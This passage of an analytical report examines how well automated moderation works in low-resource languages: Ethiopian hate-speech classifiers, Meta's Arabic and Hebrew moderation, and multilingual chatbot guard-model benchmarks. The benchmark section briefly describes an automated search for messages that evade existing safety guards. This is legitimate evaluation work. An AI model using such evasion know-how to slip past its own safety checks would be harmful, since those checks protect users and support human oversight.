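- Perspective API is a Google service that scores text for toxicity. It supports neither language, so Chala also tried it on English translations.
- AfroXLMR is a multilingual model adapted to African languages. Chala trained it further on the Amharic part of AfriHate.
- Amharic mBERT is a ready-made classifier for Amharic only.

| Classifier | Language | Posts scored | Recall | Precision | F1 |
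|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original text | Both | 0 of 838 | | | |
| Perspective, English translation | Amharic | 409 of 470 | 11% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Perspective, English translation | Afan Oromo | 278 of 368 | 9% | 100% | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR, trained on Amharic | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 64% | 91% | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR, trained on Amharic | Afan Oromo | 368 of 368 | 17% | 94% | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 56% | 86% | 0.68 |

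AfroXLMR had the best result, on Amharic, and still missed 119 of 331 hateful posts. Amharic mBERT missed 147. Its developers had reported an F1 of 0.92 on data like its training data, but its score fell by 24 points on posts from elsewhere. Chala also masked explicit slurs in the posts as an ethical precaution and says that this probably lowered recall. A classifier that had learned to look for those slurs would have lost the most useful word in the sentence. The masking affects all three tools, and nobody knows by how much.

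Chala argues that a tool with no support for a language fails invisibly. The failure is invisible in the totals a company publishes, but Perspective returned an explicit error for every post in the original languages, so an engineer who checked the error log would have noticed it straight away.

### Translating into English first

Perspective had an advantage in this test because people translated the posts, whereas a platform would have to use machine translation. It still caught only 52 of the 502 hateful posts among the 687 translated posts it scored, or 10%. Another 95 hateful posts were among the 151 it did not score, so it caught 8.7% of all 597 hateful posts.

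In practice the translations would also be worse. One person Chala interviewed showed how Facebook's translation feature had scrambled a post in Afan Oromo so badly that a reader could not tell who had done what to whom, or whether the author was attacking or defending someone.

It is less clear why Perspective did so badly on good translations. Part of the reason is probably that translation keeps the words but loses the context. "Clean the cockroaches" is a correct translation of the Amharic post, but an English reader who knew nothing of the war might think it was about pest control. The people Chala interviewed said that Ethiopian hate speech often relies on proverbs, religious phrases and shifting names for groups. Other possible reasons are unrelated to translation. Perspective scores toxicity, which only partly overlaps with hate speech, the slurs were masked, and the threshold may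 have been too high. Perfect precision with 10% recall would be expected from a very high threshold, but the audit gives only one pair of figures, so we can't tell what a lower threshold would have caught.

Chala didn't run a comparison on posts originally written in English. If Perspective also missed most English hate speech when the slurs were masked, translation would explain little of the failure. The test is good evidence against this combination of translation and classifier, but it doesn't show whether a newer language model, given a short briefing on the war, could detect hate speech in the same translations.

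### Why Afan Oromo came out so badly

The fine-tuned model's recall was 64% in Amharic but 17% in Afan Oromo. Chala blames missing training data, stating that AfriHate has none for Afan Oromo, and argues that using the same model in both languages isolates this as the cause.

Two other passages in the article don't fit this. One lists Afan Oromo among AfriHate's languages, and the other, a note under the results, says that Chala trained the model on AfriHate's Amharic portion. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) describes tweets in 15 African languages that native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The dataset does include Afan Oromo, with slightly more training data than Amharic.

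| AfriHate | Amharic | Afan Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets for training | 3,467 | 3,517 |
| Tweets for testing | 747 | 759 |
| AfroXLMR, trained on the same language | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on the same language | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on all 15 languages | 75.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, shown 20 labelled examples | 68.1 | 72.3 |

The last four rows give macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, out of 100. AfroXLMR-76L is a version of AfroXLMR whose pretraining included all 15 languages. Scores are slightly higher for Afan Oromo than for Amharic in every row. When trained and tested on the same language, AfroXLMR-76L reached an F1 on hateful tweets alone of 81.2 in Afan Oromo and 77.3 in Amharic.

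So Chala is probably right that the model failed because it had seen no labelled examples in Afan Oromo. AfriHate supports this explanation, because models that do get such examples perform well. But the examples were missing because of a choice made in the audit, as the data had been public since January 2025. Chala measured how well training in Amharic carries over to Afan Oromo, and found that it carries over poorly. This is not very surprising, since Amharic uses the Ethiopic script and Afan Oromo the Latin alphabet, and the two belong to different branches of their language family. Because of these differences, the comparison did not isolate any single cause.

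Chala's conclusion that no usable tool exists for Afan Oromo therefore goes too far, since it holds only for the three tools in the audit as Chala set them up. The obvious next step is to train AfroXLMR on both languages and run it on the same 368 posts. Recall would very likely rise well above 17%. It might approach the 64% that the model reached in Amharic, but that is a guess. AfriHate's scores may not carry over to these posts, because its test tweets came from the same collection as its training tweets, and Amharic mBERT's results show how much a classifier's performance can drop outside its own data.

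The distinction affects how much a fix costs. If a language has no labelled data, somebody has to pay native speakers to produce it. AfriHate used nine annotators for Afan Oromo alone, with four labelling each tweet. If the data exists and the operator hasn't used it, retraining costs very little by comparison. Platforms may well be making the same omission as the audit, but they do not publish what they train on.

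Chala's audit does not cover Tigrinya, although it was the language of the region where the war took place. AfriHate includes it, with 3,547 training tweets. AfroXLMR-76L scored 76.3 in Tigrinya after training on the language, close to its result in Afan Oromo, while GPT-4o with 20 examples scored only 59.6. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger, so that gap may have narrowed. The Tigrinya labels are also less reliable. Annotator agreement was only 0.46, the joint lowest of the 15 languages, so a classifier that scores well against these labels has partly learned the annotators' disagreements.

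### False alarms at a realistic prevalence

Chala concludes that every tool erred mainly by missing hate speech and that false alarms were comparatively rare. The high precision figures are weak evidence that false alarms were rare, because 71% of the sample was hate speech. When most posts are hateful, most flags will be correct almost regardless of how the classifier treats harmless posts.

The false-positive rate is more informative. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts, or 14.4%. It also caught 212 of the 331 hateful ones, or 64.0%. If both rates stay the same and hate makes up 1% of posts, precision is:

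(0.640 × 0.01) ÷ (0.640 × 0.01 + 0.144 × 0.99) = 0.0064 ÷ 0.1490 = 0.043

Precision falls from 91% to about 4%. The table shows the calculation for 100,000 Amharic posts. Its last column uses Tonneau and colleagues' estimate of 0.29% for tweets.

| Per 100,000 posts | As in Chala's sample (70.4% hateful) | 1% hateful | 0.29% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 70,426 | 1,000 | 290 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 45,106 | 640 | 186 |
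| Hateful posts missed | 25,319 | 360 | 104 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 4,255 | 14,245 | 14,347 |
| Precision | 91% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

When 1% of posts are hateful, the model raises about 40 false alarms for every hateful post it misses, which reverses the balance between the two errors. To keep its precision of 91%, it could flag only about one in 1,600 harmless posts, but it flagged one in seven.

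The 4% figure is rough because the sample had only 139 harmless posts. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9.5% to 21%, which would put precision between 6% and 3%. A bigger problem is that the harmless posts were not typical. Many came from political pages, and some were replies to hate speech. A model that wrongly flags those may not flag a wedding photo or a football result. Across all of Facebook, the false-positive rate would probably be lower than 14.4% and precision higher than 4%, but precision would still be far below 91%.

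Perspective's perfect precision is not very reassuring either. It flagged none of the 185 harmless posts it scored, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.6%. At that rate, if 1% of posts were harmful and Perspective caught 10% of them, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

This does not affect Chala's findings on recall, because recall does not depend on how common hate speech is. But the fine-tuned model already misses 36% of hateful Amharic posts, and an operator who raised its threshold to get a manageable number of flags would miss more.

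### When the flagged posts are replies to hate

Counterspeech, meaning posts that argue against hate speech, accounted for 17 of the fine-tuned model's 20 false alarms in Amharic and 20 of Amharic mBERT's 29. Chala calls this disproportionate, but the article does not give the number of counterspeech posts among the 139 harmless ones, which is needed to judge the claim.

Chala writes that Amharic mBERT flagged counterspeech at a rate approaching its 56% rate for hate. If the counterspeech rate was about 50%, the Amharic sample contained roughly 40 counterspeech posts. In that case, the fine-tuned model flagged about four in ten of them, but only about 3% of the neutral posts. These figures support describing the flagging of people who answer hate speech as "disproportionate", but not as "comparatively rare". They also give a higher estimate of precision on everyday traffic. If nearly all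 harmless posts on a platform resembled the neutral ones, precision at 1% prevalence would be about 18%.

Classifiers easily make this mistake because people who condemn a slur often quote it. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers between November 2025 and June 2026, and several had changed how they write to avoid being flagged. They paraphrase hateful posts instead of quoting them and avoid words they expect to set off the software. One volunteer, active on Facebook during the war, sometimes avoided a phrase even when discussing the phrase itself. The interviewees' explanations of why platforms acted on their posts are their own impressions, but they fit the audit's numbers.

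Muhammad and colleagues ask that nobody use models trained on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers check what such models flag. If 1% of posts were hateful, the fine-tuned model would flag 14,885 of every 100,000 Amharic posts, and 640 of those flagged would be hateful. One person would need 15 days to check them at 1,000 posts a day, the pace that former staff described for Facebook's Burmese reviewers.

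In Ethiopia, unpaid volunteers already do part of this job. They report posts, translate the platforms' rules into Amharic and Afan Oromo, and show other users how to complain. Their reports are an imperfect substitute for labels, though. Interviewees described rival political groups that report each other's posts in bulk, sometimes for real violations and sometimes to silence an opponent. A popular post may suddenly draw many complaints. If a platform trains its next classifier on the outcome, and no reviewer who knows the conflict has checked the complaints, the classifier will learn from whichever side complained more.

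## Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram: too many removals and too few

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, critics mostly accused Facebook of leaving hate speech up. During the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta left hate speech up in Hebrew and wrongly removed a great deal of harmless content in Arabic. Civil society groups wrote to the company about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board then asked for an independent review of moderation in both languages, including automated moderation. Meta hired BSR, the consultancy that had assessed its role in Myanmar, and BSR (2022) published its findings that September.

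### What BSR found

Per user, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, and it missed more violations in Hebrew. Its software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate. BSR attributed much of this to Meta having a classifier for "hostile speech", such as racist abuse and incitement, in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting, and on peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Meta left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and it removed harmless posts by some Israelis.

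The lack of a Hebrew classifier helps explain both differences. Without one, Meta's software could neither find hostile speech in Hebrew nor mistake harmless Hebrew posts for it. Any Arabic classifier that made mistakes would have caused more wrongful removals than having no classifier, so the comparison with Hebrew does not show that the Arabic classifier was unusually inaccurate.

Meta's rules also contributed to the excess removals. Its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals draws on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Because the designated groups include Hamas, which governed Gaza, Palestinians who discussed their own politics were more likely to break the policy, even when everyone involved understood the Arabic, and the penalties were steep. In one case, a contractor working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade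 blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques. Wrongful removals also left strikes on an account, which could make its other posts less visible. The strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed.

BSR found "various instances of unintentional bias" but no intentional bias. The direction of the errors is well supported, but BSR published no error rates, so their size is unknown. Meta had no figures for how common violating content was in Israel and Palestine, so BSR could not tell how much content should have been removed, or whether Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules equally often. Meta (2022) agreed to act on many of the recommendations but said this did not mean it accepted the findings.

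### A rare dialect in a common language

Arabic has about 400 million speakers and Hebrew about 10 million, according to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024). Arabic was also Facebook's third most common language. But spoken Arabic varies from country to country, and a dialect can be low-resource even when the language as a whole is not. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported from leaked documents that both the company's software and its reviewers struggled with the dialects. Facebook replied, "We still have more work to do."

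BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because it is less common and the reviewers who labeled the training data may not have known it. If a reviewer from another country mistakes a Palestinian idiom for a threat, the classifier learns to flag it, and the reviewer may then confirm the flags. This was less of a problem for Hebrew because most of its speakers live in one country and its reviewers were likely to know the context. BSR did not measure this effect, but offered it as a likely cause for Meta to investigate.

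Four of BSR's 21 recommendations bear directly on these problems. The table follows them through Meta's response and its updates.

| Recommendation | September 2022 | September 2023 | September 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region | Assessing feasibility | In progress | In progress | Complete |
| Assess a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Implementing | Complete | | |
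| Get Hebrew classifiers working | Implementing | Complete | | |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Assessing feasibility | In progress | In progress | No further action |

The second recommendation changed before Meta (2023) marked it complete. Meta had decided to add software that recognizes which Arabic dialect a post is in. This software helps send the post to the right reviewer but does not judge whether the post is harmful. If the general Arabic classifier deletes a Palestinian post automatically, better routing helps only if the author appeals and a person reviews the post. Over time, routing could also improve the classifier, because reviewers who know the dialect produce better labels.

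In its update, Meta (2024) said it had routed Arabic content "more appropriately" after the war in Gaza began, but its dialect routing system was still unfinished. Meta launched the system in November 2024, three and a half years after the fighting that prompted the review. Meta (2025) said it expected the system to reduce errors but gave no measurement of whether it had. SMEX, a digital rights group, noted that Meta had tested the system on the conflict in Sudan and asked whether the company would use it elsewhere.

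### A Hebrew classifier marked complete

Meta announced in September 2022 that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, and added that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. A year later it marked the work complete. It gave no accuracy figure either time. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights group that works with Meta on speech issues in the region, welcomed the classifier.

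Within weeks it emerged that Meta had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments. Meta had admitted internally in October 2023 that it lacked the data for the classifier to work adequately there, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, called the classifier "very ineffective" and said the group had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew that were still online. Those examples show that Meta missed violations, but they don't measure the classifier's recall, and it may never have scored some of them.

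7amleh then tested Facebook's advertising review, as Global Witness had done in Burmese and Amharic. It submitted 19 adverts in Hebrew and Arabic, some of which called for the murder of Palestinian civilians. The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist* (2023) reported that Facebook approved all of them. A filter that stopped 15% of such adverts would have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 19. Meta said it had approved them by mistake and that it can review adverts again once they are live. It withdrew its approval of the Hebrew adverts after The Intercept asked about them, but the Arabic ones remained approved. Meta did not say whether its hostile speech classifiers screen adverts at all, so the test is not evidence against the Hebrew classifier specifically. The test does show that Meta could miss blatant incitement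 in Arabic in the same weeks that Palestinians complained it was hiding harmless Arabic comments.

Meta may not have known how well its Hebrew moderation worked. Internal documents from spring 2024, which a former employee gave to The Guardian, describe a programme in which experts check moderation decisions to produce an accuracy score. The programme covered English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. For some Hebrew decisions, the documents describe scoring as "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee attributed this to a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. The former employee said such checks were only ad hoc.

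### From 80% to 25%

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal story based partly on internal documents, reported that managers made the automatic filters stricter, and then stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone. According to Ynetnews' summary of the story, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta first cut the confidence threshold for hiding a comment across the region, from 80% to 40%. This worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold there to 25%. Instagram would then hide a comment from Ramallah with a score of 30%, but not one from Cairo with the same score.

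A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the territories broke the rules, and that the company needed the lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Employees objected on an internal forum. In messages seen by the BBC, an engineer worried that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". In the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, Meta confirmed the measure and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". The company said it had since reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

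Lowering a threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but cannot reduce either. How much each rises depends on the distribution of scores, which Meta has not published. In an invented batch of 100,000 comments, 4,000 break the rules. Of the 1,000 comments that score above 80%, 900 break the rules. So do 1,200 of the 2,000 that score between 40% and 80%, and 900 of the 3,000 that score between 25% and 40%.

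| Threshold | Harmful comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 100 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 40% | 2,100 | 900 | 52.5% | 0.9% | 70% |
| 25% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 75.0% | 3.1% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% hides a little over three times as many harmful comments and 30 times as many harmless ones. This example assumes that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of harm, which is favorable to the classifier. If the classifier performs poorly on Palestinian Arabic, and only 10% of the comments in the lowest band are harmful, lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% hides 300 more harmful comments and 2,700 more harmless ones.

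Giving a dialect its own threshold can be technically justified. If a classifier gives hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic lower scores than equally hateful comments in Egyptian Arabic, a lower threshold may be needed to catch the same share of them. Vangala and Navya set separate thresholds for African languages for much the same reason, but they chose each one using labelled examples. Meta, judging by press reports, lowered its threshold because too many hateful comments were still appearing. The number that appear depends on how many are posted as well as on the share the classifier catches. If people in the territories were posting more hateful comments and the classifier worked equally well everywhere, lowering the threshold until readers there saw about as many as readers elsewhere would give both groups similar protection, but a harmless comment from Ramallah would be more likely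 to disappear than one from Cairo.

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% could do little about Hebrew comments while Instagram was not running its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on them, because there were no scores to compare with the threshold. Meta therefore tightened a filter on the Arabic dialect that BSR thought its software handled poorly, and for at least part of that time had no equivalent filter running in Hebrew.

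Hiding a comment is milder than deleting it, since users could still click to read it at the bottom of the thread. The Intercept reviewed hidden comments, including one made up of three Palestinian flag emojis and another of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta said it had no rule specific to flag emojis and hid them only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. A 25% threshold would likely produce errors like these, but nobody has shown that it caused these ones.

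Meta also lowered the thresholds of a separate classifier, for graphic and violent content, in Israel and Gaza across all languages. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned a video of dead and injured people after a strike at or near the hospital, which Meta's software had removed. The Board found that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove permitted content. Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December 2023. It reduced the harm by not issuing account strikes for some automatic removals, which the Board welcomed but considered insufficient. A higher threshold might not have kept this video up, because the software rejected the user's appeal based on its high confidence that the post broke the rules.

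### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Meta's final update on BSR's recommendations, from December 2025, contains no error rate for either language, so the recent evidence consists largely of complaints. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, a report by 7amleh and Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University, examined 3,520 cases in which Meta suppressed Palestinian content. In almost 70% of them, users did not get a clear explanation of which policy they had broken, according to Arria (2026), in *Power & Pushback*. Meta says it gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases, and in 2025 it stopped work on making them more detailed, citing higher priorities. Both statements may be true, since people are more likely to complain about removals they don't understand.

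Collections of cases cannot give a false-positive rate, because they leave out the posts that Meta handled correctly. Human Rights Watch (2023) described its own 1,050 cases as not necessarily representative. The 7amleh report's more useful finding is that the policy on dangerous organizations was the main ground for moderation both before and after October 2023. If so, a classifier that understood Palestinian Arabic perfectly would still remove many of these posts, because the policy requires it.

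The BBC found another reason to doubt that language explains everything. It compared engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on news outlets' Facebook pages in the year before 7 October 2023 and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets but rose by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere and by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli outlets. News outlets generally write in standard Arabic, so trouble with the Palestinian dialect probably doesn't explain the difference. However, engagement is an indirect measure of moderation, and Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected. It called any suggestion that it had deliberately suppressed a particular voice "unequivocally false".

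There is less evidence on Hebrew. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine*, written two years after BSR's review, said that inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant" while Meta still over-moderated content about Palestine. 7amleh's *July* (2026) report counted 308 "digital violations" for the third quarter of 2026, but the total combines censorship with hate speech and covers several platforms, so it cannot show which error is now more common.

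Meta scaled back proactive enforcement in January 2025, which makes later figures harder to interpret. Relying more on user reports should mean fewer wrongful automatic removals in Arabic and more missed hate speech in both languages. Meta rejects the claim that the change increased antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. BSR had recommended tracking hate speech by the group it attacks, which would have helped to test that claim, but Meta dropped the idea in 2025, citing limited resources.

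## Guard models tested in African and Singaporean languages

Guard models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are easier for outsiders to study than Meta's classifiers because anyone can download many of them and pay to use others. Researchers can therefore run a dozen on the same messages and publish a score for each language. Three benchmarks do this for languages missing from most safety tests. RabakBench covers four languages of Singapore, and UbuntuGuard and AfriGuard each cover ten African languages.

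### How a guard-model benchmark works

A guard-model benchmark is a collection of messages, each labeled harmful or harmless. Researchers collect or write the messages, decide on the labels, translate the messages if they want several languages, and compare each guard's verdicts with the labels. To make the guards comparable, they also set thresholds and match up the guards' different lists of harms. One guard may have a category called "harassment" where another has "insults", and a guard with no category for medical misinformation will usually fail to flag it.

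Most benchmarks report F1, which combines precision and recall. The same F1 can be good on one test set and poor on another, because F1 depends on the share of harmful messages. The table shows the scores, out of 100, of two programs that do not read the messages.

| Benchmark | Harmful share | Measure | Score for flagging everything | Score for flagging half at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench | 76.6% | F1 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
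| UbuntuGuard | about 50% | F1 | 66.7 | 50 |
| AfriGuard | about 50% | Weighted F1 | 33.3 | 50 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages, so a program that flags everything gets no credit for the harmless ones. The UbuntuGuard row is based on an assumed even split, because the researchers made one harmful and one harmless version of each dialogue, but later filtering may have changed the balance.

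None of the 13 systems tested on RabakBench has an average F1 as high as 86.7. A program that flagged everything would be useless because it would also block every harmless message, but F1 alone doesn't show this.

### Four languages in one city

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench from Singlish comments on local web forums, rewriting some as instructions to a chatbot. Language models wrote another 293 of the 1,341 messages in an automated search for Singlish that five existing guards misjudged, and a person removed any that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. Three language models then labelled all the messages by majority vote. The team had chosen these three from six candidates by comparing their labels with those of six human experts on 50 messages.

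GPT-4o mini translated the messages from Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by 20 examples per language that professional linguists had approved. The Tamil translations were harder to check because the software that compared each translation's meaning with the original was evidently weak in Tamil. It gave even the approved Tamil examples a similarity of only 31 out of 100, against 67 for Chinese and 73 for Malay.

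The 13 systems include five commercial services and eight open models. The table shows the F1 of eight of them.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
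| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

The other five averaged 69.5 (Google Cloud Model Armor), 66.2 (Azure AI Content Safety), 51.6 (PolyGuard), 51.1 (OpenAI Moderation) and about 32 (ShieldGemma).

A shortage of digital text can't explain why Amazon's service scored close to zero in Chinese, which has a vast amount of it. Most likely the service did not handle Chinese on its default settings. (Mustafa and Wu's review gives the score as 0.06, but the benchmark's own table gives 0.59.) WildGuard's decline from Singlish to Tamil looks more like a real lack of language ability, since its score in Malay, 39.0, falls between the two.

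Llama Guard 4 surprisingly did best in Tamil. It may classify Tamil accurately, or it may flag more messages in languages it handles poorly, which would raise its F1 because three quarters of the test messages are harmful. A false-positive rate for each language would show which explanation is right.

The comparison between systems is also a little unfair. The automated search looked for messages that would fool five particular guards, and four of those were among the 13 systems tested: OpenAI Moderation, Azure, Amazon's service and Llama Guard 3. Some messages are in the benchmark because one of these guards got them wrong. The comparison between languages is sounder because every system was tested on the same 1,341 messages in all four languages.

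It is less clear how far the scores apply to chatbots. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark in seven Southeast Asian languages, points out that forum comments are mostly people talking to each other, and that people talk to language models differently.

### False alarms behind a good F1

*SEA-Guard* (2026) introduces a family of guards for Southeast Asia and reports their false-positive rates and AUC, which RabakBench's main results lack. AUC is the probability that a guard gives a random harmful message a higher score than a random harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

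| Guard | Language | F1 | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | Tamil | 32.7 | 75.6% | 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Burmese | 3.1 | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Google Model Armor | Tamil | 46.5 | 62.4% | 13.2% |
| Google Model Armor | Burmese | 29.2 | 48.1% | 12.0% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | Tamil | 79.5 | 88.6% | 26.6% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | Burmese | 78.0 | 89.2% | 28.9% |

ShieldGemma has a low F1 in both Tamil and Burmese, for different reasons. In Tamil it ranks messages nearly as well as in English, where its AUC is 79.1%, so a lower threshold would help. In Burmese it ranks them barely better than chance, which no threshold can fix. It raised almost no false alarms in Burmese, which together with its F1 of 3.1 implies that it caught under 2% of the harmful messages.

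SEA-Guard has a high F1, but it wrongly flags over a quarter of harmless messages. On real traffic, where harm is rare, most of its flags would probably be wrong, as with the Amharic classifier in Chala's audit. An operator choosing a guard by F1 would pick SEA-Guard over ShieldGemma without learning that it blocks over ten times as many harmless messages as ShieldGemma does.

### Local rules in English and in ten African languages

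Some guard models check conversations for a fixed list of harms. Others read a written policy with each conversation and check whether it was broken, so operators can add local rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested both types on policies and dialogues set in Africa. These were built from questions that 155 professionals, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written for an earlier Google project in six countries. One question from Nigeria was about a belief among young smokers that their age protects them.

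GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other language models then wrote one dialogue in which the chatbot obeys the rules and one in which it breaks them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate everything into the African languages and a GPT-based grader to score the translations. They discarded any item whose policy or dialogue scored below 70%. They set this cutoff by having one native speaker in each of four languages check 20 items. This filter removed 1,265 of the 3,572 translated test items, including all of those in Tumbuka. The remaining 2,307 are spread unevenly across languages, with 435 in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja.

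Each of 15 models was tested in three conditions. In the first, the policy and dialogue were both in English. In the second, the mixed condition, the policy was in English and the dialogue was in an African language. In the third, both were in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for all eight guards and three of the seven general-purpose models.

| Model | Reads a supplied policy | All English | Mixed | All local |
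|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | No | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard 7B | No | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| CultureGuard 8B | No | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Yes | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
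| Qwen 32B (general) | Yes | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | Yes | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DeepSeek 671B (general) | Yes | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

In English, the Qwen model scores 98.56 and gpt-oss-safeguard scores 97.26. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 98.56 to a smaller Qwen model, which the table lists at 98.04.) When the dialogue is in an African language, their scores fall by 18 and 12 points, respectively. Translating the policy as well lowers each score by roughly another seven points.

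The second drop suggests a simple precaution: keep the policy in English even when the conversation is in another language. This would have helped most of the models that can read a policy, though not DynaGuard, and would have raised gpt-oss-safeguard 120B's score by almost 30 points. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding bad translations, because the policies translated much worse than the dialogues. Before filtering, the grader gave Igbo dialogues an average of 92% and Igbo policies 43%.

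The guards with a fixed list of harms are hard to judge on this test. NeMoGuard scored 36.94 even in English, which shows that many violations fell outside its list. Qwen3Guard's developers did not design it to apply supplied policies, yet its score changed by more than 11 points when only the language of the policy changed. It was the best system on RabakBench, so its low scores here may be due as much to unfamiliar input as to the languages.

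Safety training raised the all-local score of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model from 75.36 to 78.27 but lowered that of the 120-billion-parameter model from 64.61 to 51.96. Abdullahi and colleagues see a pattern in these results. The training may have tied the larger model too closely to English examples, but two models are not enough to establish this, and answers in the wrong format would produce the same drop.

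The error rates by language are also uncertain. When everything was in the local language, the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili items, 32% of the Zulu ones and 44% of the Nyanja ones, but there were so few Nyanja items that each one changes the rate by 2.6 percentage points. In the mixed condition, Ewe had the highest error rate, at 41%, which the paper attributes to the underlying models' limited ability in Ewe. But the quality filter removed none of the 345 Ewe items, while it removed 290 of the 388 in Igbo, a language with far more digital text, and no Ewe speaker checked the translations. If the grader could not detect mistakes in Ewe, some of the errors that the paper attributes to the guards were caused by Google Translate's mistranslations.

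### A small guard against a large one

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) is larger and had more human checking. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. Grok 3, a language model, wrote scenarios in English set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so a guard can't do well just by recognizing the topic. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, native speakers corrected them, and three native speakers per language labelled the prompts.

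All three labellers agreed on 98.8% of the prompts, probably because most were clear cases, like the posts in Chala's audit. The researchers had asked Grok only for requests that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal". They also asked labellers with low agreement to recheck their labels.

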